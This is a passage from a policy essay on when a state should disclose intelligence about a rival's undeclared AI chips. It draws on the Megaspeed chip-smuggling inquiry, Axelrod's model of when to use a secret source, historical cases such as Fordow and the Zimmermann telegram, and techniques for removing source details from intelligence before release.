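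Prosecutors usually have to reveal more as a case goes on. On 8 December 2026 they unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one and adds the Chinese electronics executive Shuwei "Sam" Shao as a defendant. The March announcement had only described what the messages were about, but the new indictment quotes some of them word for word. According to Farrell, Liaw allegedly thanked Shao "for bringing big business" in one message from April 2025. Liaw and Shao now know that investigators have read that exchange, and can consider which phones or accounts contained it. Liaw is awaiting trial, which is likely to reveal much more, although courts have special rules for secret evidence.

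Leaving out a name gives limited protection. The new indictment refers to one executive only as "Owner-1", but Farrell could match that person's corporate history to someone newspapers had already named. State A should expect State B's officers to be at least as capable of identifying "a person familiar with the order".

### The Megaspeed inquiry

That executive worked for Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, and most of what the public knows about the investigation into it came from leaks. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by a Chinese spy* (Deutscher, 2026) summarises a New York Times account of how it began. A Commerce official visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia and found the chips in boxes instead of server racks, which suggested that the company might be about to send them elsewhere. The Justice Department's *Joint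 Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) is vaguer and attributes the inquiry to "proactive monitoring". Both accounts may well be true, but a smuggler could learn from the New York Times account to unpack the chips before the next visit.

Between June 2024 and February 2026, Megaspeed bought at least $4.8 billion worth of equipment containing Nvidia technology, according to trade records cited by the advocacy outlet YAC News in *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026). Sources told The New York Times that about $2 billion worth of chips were bound for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that customers in China appeared to use. A tracker would be little help with chips like these, because it would show them at the locations listed in their paperwork. To find out who is using them, investigators need contracts,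 payments, network records or conversations.

In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials visited Megaspeed for an end-use check, an inspection to confirm that a buyer is using goods as it promised. They also interviewed its chief executive. After that visit, Megaspeed's leaders must have known that the US government was interested in its chips.

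Later that summer Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, telephoned Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS. Teter wanted to know whether BIS had played a part in Singapore's detention of a Megaspeed executive, according to *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe* (Yildirim, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. In August Teter emailed the agents on the case to say that Kessler had allowed Nvidia to contact them. Investigators were then told to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler and, separately, ordered not to name Megaspeed in external communications. Commerce has not said which official gave the instruction about Nvidia.

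The order not to name Megaspeed could have been ordinary caution. If an investigator names the firm in a letter to a bank or freight company, everyone who reads it learns whom the government suspects, and one of them may warn the firm. But an investigator who can't name the firm will also find it hard to request its records. Megaspeed already knew it was under suspicion, so the caution would have protected the details of the case more than its existence.

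The people involved deny interference. A BIS spokesman said the bureau conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book". A Commerce official said Kessler had told the agents the same thing and had not directed them to share information with Nvidia. Nvidia said Teter had called to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments. As YAC News points out, the order of events does not show that the call led to the instruction, or that the instruction changed any decision in the case.

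The Justice Department asked BIS to pause its work and then took over, but published accounts differ on when and why. In their joint statement, the departments imply a routine handover some time after the June 2025 visit, whereas Deutscher puts it in 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report that connects the halt with Nvidia's intervention. The pause alone proves little, because prosecutors sometimes ask another agency to stand back when two sets of investigators could alert a suspect or spoil each other's evidence.

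On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies had electronically surveilled a Megaspeed executive whom American authorities believed to be a Chinese asset. Intelligence officials had reportedly briefed President Trump in 2025, and he took no action. The officials believed that Nvidia's chief executive did not know the Megaspeed executive was trying to gather information for China. Nvidia said that such customers received no sensitive trade secrets and that it had investigated and "debunked" the diversion allegations the year before. Reports about the call to Kessler and the stalled inquiry followed on 9 November.

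Megaspeed denied wrongdoing. When the November reports appeared, prosecutors had not publicly charged anybody over its purchases. On 8 December, they charged Shao with helping to divert servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, some of whom allegedly had ties to the Chinese military (Justice Department, *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Neither the company nor the executive under surveillance is a defendant. The Justice Department has also said it has no evidence that Nvidia's chief executive broke the law (Scribner, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, 2026).

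### What the leaks may have cost

The leaks could alert Megaspeed to the surveillance, but not to the export inquiry, which it had known about for at least 16 months by October 2026. The executive could now review old calls and messages and consider which ones American officials had heard or read. So could everyone who had been in contact with the executive, including Chinese intelligence officers if American suspicions were right.

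The damage would be greatest if the surveillance was still running when the report came out, because the executive would then have had good reason to change phones and stop talking. Deutscher describes surveillance that the agencies had conducted but gives no start or end date. The executive already had reason to be cautious after being interviewed by American agents and detained in Singapore, and might have stopped saying anything useful on the phone more than a year before newspapers mentioned the surveillance.

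It is harder to judge how badly the method was damaged, because Deutscher's summary doesn't say what kind of electronic surveillance was used. That omission protects the method in the same way as the gaps in the March indictment. Naming the target weakens that protection, because Chinese technicians can examine one person's devices and accounts far more easily than those of everyone in the chip trade.

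The best argument for publication is that secrecy may have protected officials as well as sources. If a supplier's lawyer could halt an inquiry, or if a president heard about a suspected spy and did nothing, the public and Congress had good reason to know, and the officials responsible were unlikely to tell them. On 17 November the Commerce and Justice departments confirmed the criminal investigation and published a timeline, although they don't normally comment on open cases. Senator Maria Cantwell challenged Commerce's handling of restrictions on the company, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). The charges against Shao came 40 days after the first report.

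The newspapers deserve little credit for those charges. The Justice Department says it had been investigating for over a year, and it had brought the original case in March. The reports about the stalled inquiry would have made just as much sense without mentioning how American intelligence had watched the executive. The surveillance did help explain why officials took the suspicion seriously, but the words "US intelligence believes" would have conveyed most of this while revealing less about how the intelligence was gathered.

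The leak may also have been illegal. Under American law it is a crime to give classified information about communications intelligence to somebody who isn't authorised to receive it. An official who told a reporter about the surveillance may have committed that crime, unless the information had been declassified or someone with the authority to approve the disclosure had done so. The Times attributed its account to people familiar with the matter, which could include former officials, or people outside government who had heard about it second-hand. Whether a disclosure is legal doesn't determine whether it does harm. The release of the British telegrams was authorised, but it still ruined a method.

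No public record shows that the Megaspeed reports damaged intelligence collection. In their joint statement, the two departments complained that inaccurate information was circulating but did not mention a lost source or a failed operation. Nobody has published evidence that trackers found fewer chips after August 2025, either. The departments counted 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, but many of those cases may rest on evidence investigators collected before the tracker report.

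This silence is only weak evidence that nothing was lost. An agency that announced the loss of a channel would confirm to its targets that the channel had worked and help them decide which old conversations to worry about. The agency also may not know whether a disclosure caused the loss. When a target goes quiet after a newspaper report, the cause could be the report, a new phone or a lawyer's advice.

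## Deciding whether and when to disclose

By this point State A has some idea of what it might lose by releasing the intelligence, whether the sales manager, the trackers, or the channel that supplied the messages. Whether the release is worth that risk depends on what State A would gain from it and what would happen if it said nothing.

### What a release could achieve

State A should decide what it wants before it considers what to release, because different aims require different amounts of evidence. It might want inspectors to visit the leased building, State B to correct its declaration, or allies to put pressure on State B. Inspectors need an address, which only 15 people at the distributor know, and allies need enough detail to believe the claim. Getting State B to correct its declaration might require almost no evidence if its officials already fear that State A knows about the chips.

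The best recent evidence on what disclosure achieves comes from Ukraine. In late 2021 and early 2022 the United States published intelligence that Russia was preparing to invade, and Russia invaded anyway. INSS (2022), an Israeli security institute, concluded that disclosure can disrupt and delay a determined adversary but can do little to stop one. Disclosure worked better against covert operations, some of which Russia apparently cancelled after the United States exposed them. In *Out of the Shadows*, a study for the US Army War College, Jones (2026) also doubts that disclosure deters, but credits it with helping to unite allies and making Russia's security services spend time looking for traitors.

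Hiding chips is more like a covert operation than an invasion, because much of the benefit depends on secrecy. Jon Finer, then deputy national security adviser, made a similar point about countries that considered arming Russia. They wanted to do it secretly, so exposure put them on the defensive, according to AFCEA's *Doubling Down on Transparency and Downgraded Intelligence*. Finer believed that this had dissuaded several of them, including China. But *Inside the White House Program to Share America's Secrets* (Calabresi, 2024) reports that months of intelligence releases failed to stop North Korea from sending weapons. The officials who claimed the successes also ran the programme, and nobody knows what China would have done without the disclosures.

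Conditions in Ukraine were also unusually favourable. NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, argues that they eased the usual "disclosure dilemma" between the effect of a release and the risk to sources. For example, commercial satellites could photograph Russian troops massing at the border, but not the inside of State B's leased building.

### What silence would cost

If State A says nothing, State B keeps using the chips while State A keeps to any limits it accepted in return for State B's declaration. Forty thousand chips running day and night provide about 29 million chip-hours a month. Unlike a secret reactor, which gives its owner nothing until it is finished, a hidden data centre is useful from the day it is switched on.

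Keeping intelligence secret can also leave the public believing something false. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson write in Good Authority that President Eisenhower had aerial photographs showing that the Soviet Union was not ahead in missiles. He kept them secret, and American voters went into the 1960 election worrying about a "missile gap" that did not exist.

The secret may come out later anyway. Eric Green, who then handled Russia at the National Security Council (NSC), told Calabresi it would have been "untenable" for people to learn afterwards that the White House had known about the invasion plans. State A's allies would probably be just as angry to learn that it had known about the chips for three years.

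### The gain/loss assessment

American military planners call this comparison an intelligence gain/loss assessment. Commanders are supposed to make one before acting in a foreign computer network, since the action may reveal that American agencies are already collecting intelligence there. They weigh the damage to collection against the expected benefit and consider whether they could get the same result another way. That last step also matters for State A, which may not need to disclose anything if the building is due for a routine inspection in six weeks.

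Similar tests apply when the United States gives secrets to foreigners. ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* requires a release to fit American policy and offer an identifiable benefit. Some releases normally need approval from the Director of National Intelligence, who must first consult the agency that collected the information. These include any release that would identify a source, even by job title, and any that would tell a country what American intelligence knows about it. The second kind also requires a "clear and overriding benefit" unless that country helped to collect the information.

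If State A had the same rules, it would need this approval both to confront State B privately and to name the building in public. If an ally had supplied the intercepted messages, State A could not pass them on without the ally's consent.

Under President Biden, the White House set up a routine process for such decisions. Officials filled in a form with the proposed wording, the origin of the intelligence, the intended user and the reason for releasing it. They could propose only high-confidence assessments. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, approved about two thirds of the proposals, but told Calabresi that the intelligence agencies made the final decision on each piece of information.

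Requests to clear intelligence for release had usually taken weeks, but in September 2023 officials cleared details of a Serbian military build-up near Kosovo in only two days. Serbian troops began to pull back within days of the release, although Britain had also announced that it was sending more soldiers.

Disclosure always causes some loss. As Jones points out, every release identifies a person or organisation that the United States is watching, however carefully officials vet the text, and the target can then improve its security. The size of the loss depends on what the target already knew. When President Kennedy published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, the Soviet Union had long known about the U-2 aircraft that took them, and War on the Rocks' *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond* suggests that this made his decision easier. Carnegie and Carson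 still describe the damage as considerable. Both could be right, since the Soviet Union may have known about the aircraft without knowing how sharp its pictures were.

### Now or on a better occasion

A gain/loss assessment compares releasing the evidence today with not releasing it, but doesn't show whether State A should save the source for something more important next year. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, studied that problem for spies, double agents and broken codes. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted his analysis to software flaws that an attacker can exploit until somebody fixes them.

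Their model needs four quantities:

- V is the value of the source to its owner, including all its future uses.
- P is the chance that the source survives until next year if the owner doesn't use it.
- S is the chance that it survives until next year if the owner does.
- w is the discount factor. If w is 0.9, a benefit next year is worth 90% of the same benefit now.

Suppose State A has one occasion a year to disclose, and the roll of a die determines how much it would gain, from 1 to 6. It sees this year's roll before it decides, but can't predict later ones. If it discloses, it gets the stake, s, plus a source that is worth wSV on average. If it waits, it gets only the source, which is then worth wPV. It should therefore disclose when

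s + wSV ≥ wPV, or s ≥ wV(P − S).

The right-hand side is the future value that State A can expect to lose by disclosing. Axelrod and Iliev give a threshold for the stakes rather than this inequality, but the inequality follows directly from their equation.

To use the rule, State A needs to know V, which depends on its own policy. Take w = P = 0.9 and S = 0.2, so that the source would probably survive another year of silence but not a disclosure. If State A discloses whenever it rolls 4 or more, it does so half the time and gains 5 on average. So

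V = ½(5 + 0.9 × 0.2 × V) + ½(0.9 × 0.9 × V),

which gives V = 2.5/0.505, or about 4.95. No other threshold does better. The rule then requires a stake of at least 0.9 × 4.95 × 0.7 ≈ 3.12, so a 3 is slightly too low and a 4 is enough.

State A doesn't need to judge the threshold very precisely, because it would lose less than 1% of the value by disclosing at 3 as well. Large errors matter more, especially if State A is too cautious. It would lose 14% of the value by disclosing at every opportunity, but 32% by waiting for a 6, because there would be a one in three chance of losing the source before a 6 came up.

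The threshold moves when the assumptions change. The first three rows below apply the published model directly, and the others vary it.

| Assumptions | V | Lowest stake worth disclosing for |
|---|---|---|
| w = P = 0.9, S = 0.2 | 4.95 | 4 |
| The same, but P falls to 0.5 | 4.30 | 2 |
| The same, but sanitizing raises S to 0.6 | 8.11 | 3 |
| The same, but an occasion arises only every three years | 4.22 | 2 |
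| The same, but the stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 | 20.00 | 16 |
| The same, but the source's secret reports are worth 1 a year | 7.08 | 5 |
| The same, but the secret reports are worth 2 a year | 10.53 | None |

A source that will probably be lost soon is worth using soon. If smugglers have started telling one another about trackers, State A gains little by keeping the trackers secret for another year. The same applies if the sales manager is about to leave the distributor, although State A should wait to disclose until the manager is out of State B's reach.

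Sanitizing a release, by removing the details that point to the source, raises V by more than 60%, from 4.95 to 8.11, if the sanitized claim works as well as the full one. If it is less effective, V falls in proportion, so sanitizing is better only when the sanitized claim achieves more than about 61% (4.95/8.11) of the full claim's effect.

State A can also choose its approach case by case. At exactly 61%, it would do best to stay silent when the stakes are 1 or 2, release a sanitized claim when they are 3 or 4, and release everything when they are 5 or 6. This would raise V to about 5.19. Even a fairly weak sanitized claim may therefore be worth making when the stakes are moderate.

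The row for rare occasions follows a point in Axelrod's notes. If a source runs the same risk every year but important events are far apart in peacetime, its owner is more likely to lose it before the next event and so has more reason to use it now. Disputes over chip declarations might well be rare. But Axelrod and Iliev think the biggest events in international affairs matter far more than typical ones, as in the row where the stakes double each time. In that row, State A should save its source for the top two of the six outcomes.

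### Where the model misleads

The last two rows of the table correct what is probably the model's greatest weakness for this purpose. Axelrod and Iliev give a resource no value in the years when its owner does not use it. That is reasonable for a software flaw, but an informant keeps providing valuable reports in those years. If the reports are worth 1 a year to State A, it should wait for a 5. If they are worth 2, it should never disclose, even for a 6.

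This may explain why an intelligence agency and a foreign ministry can reach opposite conclusions about the same source. An agency that values the reports at 2 will object to every release, and a ministry that values them at zero will want to publish at 4. They could make some progress by listing the decisions the reports have changed in the past year. If there are none, the agency's figure is probably too high.

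State A would also have to guess P and S. Axelrod and Iliev offer some benchmarks for software, such as the finding that attacks using unknown flaws lasted 312 days on average, but there are no similar benchmarks for informants in the chip trade. Even experts can get S badly wrong. Axelrod and Iliev argue that China wasted a powerful means of coercion on a minor dispute when it cut off rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010 to free a fishing captain. In their view, China could not use it again in the same way because importers then invested in other suppliers. But when China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, several foreign carmakers had to halt production, which suggests that the resource had survived much better than Axelrod and Iliev expected.

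In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin argue that the model defines stakes too vaguely to be useful, because politicians in a crisis tend to think that everything is at stake. They add that it has no explicit term for losses, such as the diplomatic damage when Germany discovered that its chancellor's phone had been tapped. State A could subtract such losses from the stake, but it would then have to assign a numerical value to the sales manager's life.

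Paulson and Griffin also object that next year's stakes depend on this year's, whereas each roll of a die is independent. In their model, if gains and losses stay constant or shrink steadily, the owner should either use a resource immediately or never use it. The shrinking case may fit hidden chips fairly well, since the chips become less important as newer ones replace them. When Paulson and Griffin let the gains rise and fall at random, the best date varied widely. But they picked the best date in each simulation after seeing how the gains had turned out, which officials can't do.

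Axelrod also assumes that the decision to use a source doesn't affect the stakes, but State B can influence them. If its officials guess that State A will stay silent about anything below a 4, they can hide 40,000 chips this year and another 40,000 next year, so that each addition rates only a 3. State A should therefore judge the stake by the total State B has hidden, rather than by the latest shipment.

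Axelrod warns that leaders may be most overconfident in predicting an opponent's behaviour when the stakes are large. An official who expects State B to admit inspectors within a week of an announcement should probably distrust that expectation.

### Chips can leave before inspectors arrive

Unlike a nuclear reactor, the 40,000 chips can be moved. They are in about 5,000 servers, which weigh roughly 130 kilograms each if they are of the H100 generation, or 650 tonnes altogether. If a crew takes half an hour to disconnect and pack one server, 25 crews working around the clock could empty the building in 100 hours, and 200 lorries carrying 25 servers each could take everything away. Newer liquid-cooled racks hold 72 chips and weigh more than a tonne, so they are more awkward to disconnect, but workers can move them whole.

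Inspectors who arrive a month later would find a large electricity supply, a cooling plant and an empty hall. State B could say that it had planned a data centre and changed its mind. Chips leave nothing comparable to the particles that uranium often leaves, which inspectors can detect years afterwards.

Negotiating access to a suspected site can take months, as it did in North Korea. In August 1998 the New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies suspected the country of building a secret nuclear plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. That November, an American delegation negotiated for 12 hours in Pyongyang without getting acceptable access, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site*. North Korea at first wanted $300 million in compensation. The Arms Control Association reported that it dropped this demand and agreed to a visit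 in March 1999, and that the United States provided a pilot project for growing potatoes.

A team of 14 Americans inspected the site from 20 to 22 May 1999, about nine months after the newspaper report, and found a large, empty tunnel complex. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reproduces the official account.

North Korea had had plenty of time to remove equipment from Kumchang-ri, but it probably didn't need to. The tunnels were unfinished, and the State Department said nobody would have expected to see nuclear equipment at that stage, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999). A second team found the site unchanged a year later (US State Department, *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility*, 2000). The suspicion was most likely wrong, or at least premature. The unfinished tunnels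 helped inspectors work this out. A finished data hall would tell them much less, and State A might never learn whether its informant had been mistaken or State B had moved the chips.

It isn't clear that anyone in Washington chose the timing of that disclosure. Quinones, a former State Department official who had travelled widely in North Korea, argued in *North Korea's Underground Construction* that members of the intelligence community had leaked the suspicion to influence policy towards the country. Quinones noted that North Koreans built many kinds of facility underground, and urged Washington to demand an inspection before drawing conclusions. By the time American negotiators sought access, though, the story was in the newspapers and North Korea already knew which mountain they wanted to see.

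State A should therefore arrange access before it names the building, or at least demand access on the same day. It could also have satellites photograph the site frequently, starting before the announcement. If 200 lorries then arrive at the loading bay, the pictures would be new evidence that doesn't depend on the sales manager.

Even a disclosure that comes too late for inspectors would force State B to find another building with 40 megawatts of power and install everything again. If an hour on one chip is worth $2, a month out of use would cost State B about $58 million, which is small compared with the perhaps $2 billion it has spent on the servers.

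The address can also go out of date while State A is deciding. If State B has a 5% chance each month of moving the chips for reasons of its own, the address has a 54% chance of still being right after a year (0.95^12 ≈ 0.54).

### Getting the declaration before showing evidence

Suppose State B has hidden chips in two buildings, and State A knows about only one of them. If State A reveals that building's address and asks for an explanation, State B can apologise for an oversight, add the building to its declaration and keep the other one secret. If State A asks for a complete declaration first, State B has to guess what State A knows. If it then declares only one building, it has an even chance of concealing the one State A knows about. It may decide that declaring both is safer, which would give State A the complete declaration it wanted without revealing any evidence.

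A false answer is also useful to State A, because State B will find it harder to blame an earlier omission on a clerical error after its government has confirmed in writing that the list is complete.

Iraq is an example of both sequences. After the 1991 Gulf War it had to declare its banned weapons to UNSCOM, the UN inspectorate, and for years it denied having had an offensive biological weapons programme. Inspectors then found that it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient used to cultivate bacteria, which was far more than its hospitals needed. They confronted Iraq with this evidence, and on 1 July 1995 it admitted producing biological agents in bulk, which explained the growth medium, but still denied putting them into weapons.

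On 8 August, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraqi officials didn't know what he would tell the inspectors. On 17 August they admitted that Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and later specified 166 bombs and 25 warheads. They also revealed a crash programme to make a nuclear weapon from reactor fuel. On 20 August they led inspectors to a chicken farm that held hundreds of thousands of pages of documents, and blamed Kamel for hiding them. UNSCOM's chairman did not interview Kamel until 22 August, so Iraq made these admissions before inspectors had heard anything from him.

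This is good evidence that a government admits more when it doesn't know what its accuser knows. But few states could create that much uncertainty on purpose. Kamel knew nearly everything, and Iraq knew he had gone and badly wanted the UN to lift sanctions. A sales manager at a distributor would frighten State B much less. Even after Kamel left, Iraq did not tell the whole truth, and inspectors later rejected its revised account of the biological programme as incomplete.

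Asking for a declaration first also takes time, and an unexpected request may prompt State B to move the chips. A routine request avoids this problem. If the treaty requires a new declaration every January, State A could wait until State B has filed the next one and demand an inspection that same week. Sealed declarations, which states would file in advance and open only in a dispute, could have the same effect at any time of year. But if the next declaration is 11 months away, State A may have to choose between waiting to make a stronger accusation and demanding an inspection while the chips are still in the building.

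### When the other side moves first

The United States faced a similar choice over Fordow, an enrichment plant that Iran built inside a mountain near Qom. American officials later said they had known about the site for several years before they revealed it. They had waited because they wanted strong evidence that it was an enrichment plant. If they had revealed the site early, Iran could have claimed the tunnels were for something else, and nobody could have proved otherwise.

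Then Iran apparently learned that the plant had been discovered. On 21 September 2009 it sent the IAEA a short letter that said it was building a second enrichment plant but did not give the location. The United States briefed the agency with its own intelligence on 24 September, and the next day President Obama and the leaders of Britain and France announced the discovery.

In the model's terms, P had fallen sharply. Iran knew that foreign intelligence services were watching the site, so American officials had much less to gain from keeping their knowledge secret. But the stake had also fallen, because Iran could now say that it had declared the plant voluntarily, and that its agreement with the IAEA required notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA replied that Iran should have reported the plant as soon as it decided to build it. An announcement a month earlier would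 have denied Iran this defence.

Inspectors reached Fordow on 26 October, 31 days after the announcement. They found a plant in an advanced stage of construction, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges but none yet installed. The delay did little harm, because Iran couldn't move a plant built inside a mountain. Disclosure brought the secret plant under inspection but did not close it. Iran later enriched uranium there for years, and the United States bombed the site in June 2025.

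State A would have less time to prepare its case, because State B could keep running the chips while State A waited, and could move them within a week. State A should also expect State B to find out about the investigation and declare the building first. American officials were able to respond to Iran's letter within four days because they had been preparing their evidence for years. If State A needed the usual few weeks to clear a release, other governments would hear only State B's version in the meantime.

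## Removing source details before release

State A could shorten those weeks by preparing a releasable text in advance, which requires sanitizing its intelligence. Deleting the source's name is easy, but the claim itself may still identify the source if only a few people could have known it.

### Tear lines

American agencies remove some source details when they first write a report, by including a passage called a tear line that gives the report's substance without them. On paper, the reader could tear the page along a printed line and pass on the less secret part. *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets the rules. A tear line must agree with the original report and suit the widest readership that security allows. It may leave out eight kinds of information,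 including anything that identifies a source and anything a foreign government supplied on restrictive terms.

Most reports about threats must carry a tear line if readers would otherwise need the originating agency's permission to pass them on, though the President's daily briefing is one of the exceptions. If the tear line is missing or too vague, another agency can request a better one. The originating agency should usually answer within seven days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to Americans or their infrastructure. A request about forty thousand chips in a leased building would probably fall under the seven-day deadline. The requester may suggest wording, but the originating agency has to approve it. An agency that refuses must give reasons, and a dispute can go up to the Director of National Intelligence.

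A tear line is often still classified at a lower level, in which case it must be declassified before it is published. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) explains that the originating agency can declassify its own intelligence, but the President can too, as can the Director after consulting the agency's head. Intelligence can therefore be declassified over the originating agency's objection. In July 2026 President Trump said that the acting director, Pulte, could declassify "whatever" he wanted (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*). One former official warned that careless use of this power could get people killed. The written rules may also change, since ODNI's archived list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, describes them as under review.

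Tear lines appeal to State A mainly because they save time. If the sales manager's first report had come with the approved sentence "State B has bought AI chips that it has not declared," the foreign ministry could have asked to show that sentence to an ally straight away, without anyone reopening the full report.

### From the secret report to a public statement

Suppose State A's secret report says:

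> We judge with high confidence that State B has 40,000 undeclared AI chips at 12 Canal Street, Eastport. A sales manager who saw every order says the chips arrived in 5,000 servers. Trackers in two shipments reached the building on 3 May and 9 June. On 11 June an official wrote to a colleague, "Keep Canal Street off the January list."

The editors start by separating the conclusions from the evidence. There are four conclusions: State B has undeclared chips, it has 40,000 of them, they are in a specific building, and officials hid them on purpose. State A needs to release only the first and third to request an inspection.

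Next, they list what each detail would reveal to State B.

| Detail | What State B's analysts could infer | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| "Saw every order" | The source is one of a few people with access to the whole account | Delete it |
| 40,000 chips in 5,000 servers | State A has seen or heard the order total | Replace it with a lower bound |
| Trackers arriving on two dates | Which shipments carried them, and who handled those crates | Delete it |
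| The official's words | Which phone or account to abandon | Delete them |
| The address | State A knows the exact site | Give it only to inspectors, and describe the area in public |

The fourth conclusion, that officials knew about the chips, is the hardest to keep in the release because, even without the quotation, it suggests that State A has read the officials' messages or recruited one of them. ODNI generally forbids releases to foreigners that would reveal a collection activity "either directly or by inference", unless the Director approves. State A would do better to leave official involvement out of its first statement, even though State B can then blame a company.

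If State A generalizes the total to the obvious range, 30,000 to 50,000, State B's analysts might suspect that it knows the exact figure, because they know the true total is exactly in the middle. "At least 25,000" reveals less and is still true. "About 25,000" would be false, and would break the rule in ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) that a sanitized text must match the original's facts, judgments and confidence levels. Changing "probably" to "certainly" would break the same rule. Where generalizing a detail would remove too much, State A can delay releasing it until more people know it. For example, it could release the address after installers have visited.

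The editors then look for a second source that they can show. Commercial satellite images might reveal that the building has a new substation and a new cooling plant. The public statement could then say:

> State A judges with high confidence that State B has at least 25,000 undeclared AI chips in a large leased building in the eastern docks of Eastport. Commercial satellite images show that the building gained a substation and a cooling plant this year.

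Before releasing the draft, State A should give it to two analysts who haven't seen the secret report. One plays State B's counterintelligence service, with a file of everything State A has already published, and writes down who the source might be. The other plays an inspector and tries to find the building. If the first analyst names the distributor's sales department, or the second can't find the Canal Street building, the draft needs more work. The officers who wrote the secret report can't judge either question well because they already know the answers.

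Finally, the agencies that collected the intelligence have to agree. Three may be involved here, one for each source, and each could approve its own sentence without noticing what the sentences reveal together. For some terrorism reports, ODNI has the National Counterterrorism Center bring all the affected agencies into one meeting to agree on the wording and the recipients. State A should do the same. It can also save time by marking routine material in advance. ODNI encourages a marking that lets a disclosure officer decide on foreign release without going back to the agency that wrote the report.

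### Could an inspector still find the building?

State B already knows where its chips are, so giving a vague location conceals only how precisely State A has located them. It also makes the inspectors' job harder.

Suppose Eastport has 300 buildings large enough for the chips. Thirty of them are in the eastern docks, and three of those have a new substation and cooling plant. Inspectors visit one building a day in random order, starting as soon as State A makes its announcement. State B starts moving servers at the same moment and needs 100 hours to empty the building, so it removes 24% of them each day. Inspectors who pick the right building on the first morning find all the chips, and on the next four mornings they would find 76%, 52%, 28% and 4%. These five shares add up to 2.6, so with 30 candidates the inspectors can expect to find 2.6/30 of the chips, or about 9%.

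| Location in the release | Buildings that fit | Share of the chips inspectors can expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| 12 Canal Street | 1 | 100% |
| Eastern docks, with a new substation and cooling plant | 3 | 76% |
| Eastern docks | 30 | 9% |
| Eastport | 300 | 1% |

An inspector could therefore still use the sanitized statement, but only because of its second sentence. That sentence is also the safest to publish, since it comes entirely from commercial images. Cutting it would remove most of the release's practical value without making the sales manager much safer.

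In reality, inspectors wouldn't visit buildings at random, and State B might need a day or two to find enough lorries. Both would improve the results in the lower rows of the table. A delay in granting access would worsen the results in every row.

### Substitution

In substitution, a state releases evidence from a source it can risk exposing and doesn't mention the source it needs to protect. For example, it might release satellite images in place of the sales manager's report. Ideally, the substitute is a copy of the same document obtained elsewhere.

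Britain disclosed intelligence in 1917 without exposing how it was obtained. That January, Arthur Zimmermann, the German foreign minister, offered Mexico an alliance if the United States entered the First World War, and promised to support Mexico in recovering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. British codebreakers intercepted the telegram and read enough of it to see that it could bring the Americans into the war. But publishing it would have revealed that Britain could read German codes. It could also have revealed that Britain was monitoring an American diplomatic cable, which the US government had let German diplomats use.

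The German embassy in Washington had forwarded the telegram to Mexico City through a commercial telegraph company, so Britain obtained a second copy in Mexico. That copy had a different date and heading, and it was in an older code that the British could read more fully. American newspapers printed the text on 1 March with the date 19 January, when the embassy had forwarded it, instead of 16 January, when Berlin had sent it. German officials concluded that the leak was on the American side of the Atlantic. They questioned their legation in Mexico about how it stored telegrams, and British codebreakers read that exchange too.

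The substitute was also easy to check. American officials got their own copy from the telegraph company in Washington, and a British codebreaker deciphered it with them at the American embassy in London. Zimmermann then removed any remaining doubt by admitting he had sent it.

State A might be able to do something similar with the server maker's list of serial numbers, which is probably in a different order and format from the distributor's. If the server maker is in State A or a friendly country, State A could ask for the list and publish an extract. State B's officers could then compare the extract with the distributor's files and find that the layouts don't match. But the server maker's list would only show that the chips exist and who bought them, not that they are on Canal Street.

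During the Cuban missile crisis, photographs served as a public substitute for intelligence from a human source. On 25 October 1962 Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, showed the Security Council pictures of Soviet missiles in Cuba taken from U-2 aircraft. According to War on the Rocks, the world learned only later that the United States and Britain had also relied on Oleg Penkovsky, an officer in Soviet military intelligence. Penkovsky had supplied technical documents that helped American analysts identify the photographed missiles and estimate how soon they would be ready to fire. President Kennedy needed that estimate, but Stevenson could show the Security Council that the missiles were there without it.

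Stevenson used the photographs to make the public case without Penkovsky, but this did not protect Penkovsky, because the KGB had already arrested him on 22 October, three days before Stevenson spoke, after watching him for months. The Soviet Union executed him the following May.

Looking for a substitute can give the source away. If State A orders new commercial images of 12 Canal Street and nothing else, the satellite company's staff will know which building interests it. Buying archive images of the whole city is safer. State B's officers will also ask whether State A could have noticed this building from above, given how many large buildings have cooling equipment. State A can prepare for this by screening every large building in Eastport for new substations and cooling equipment, and keeping the results. It would then have a genuine second way to identify the same three buildings.

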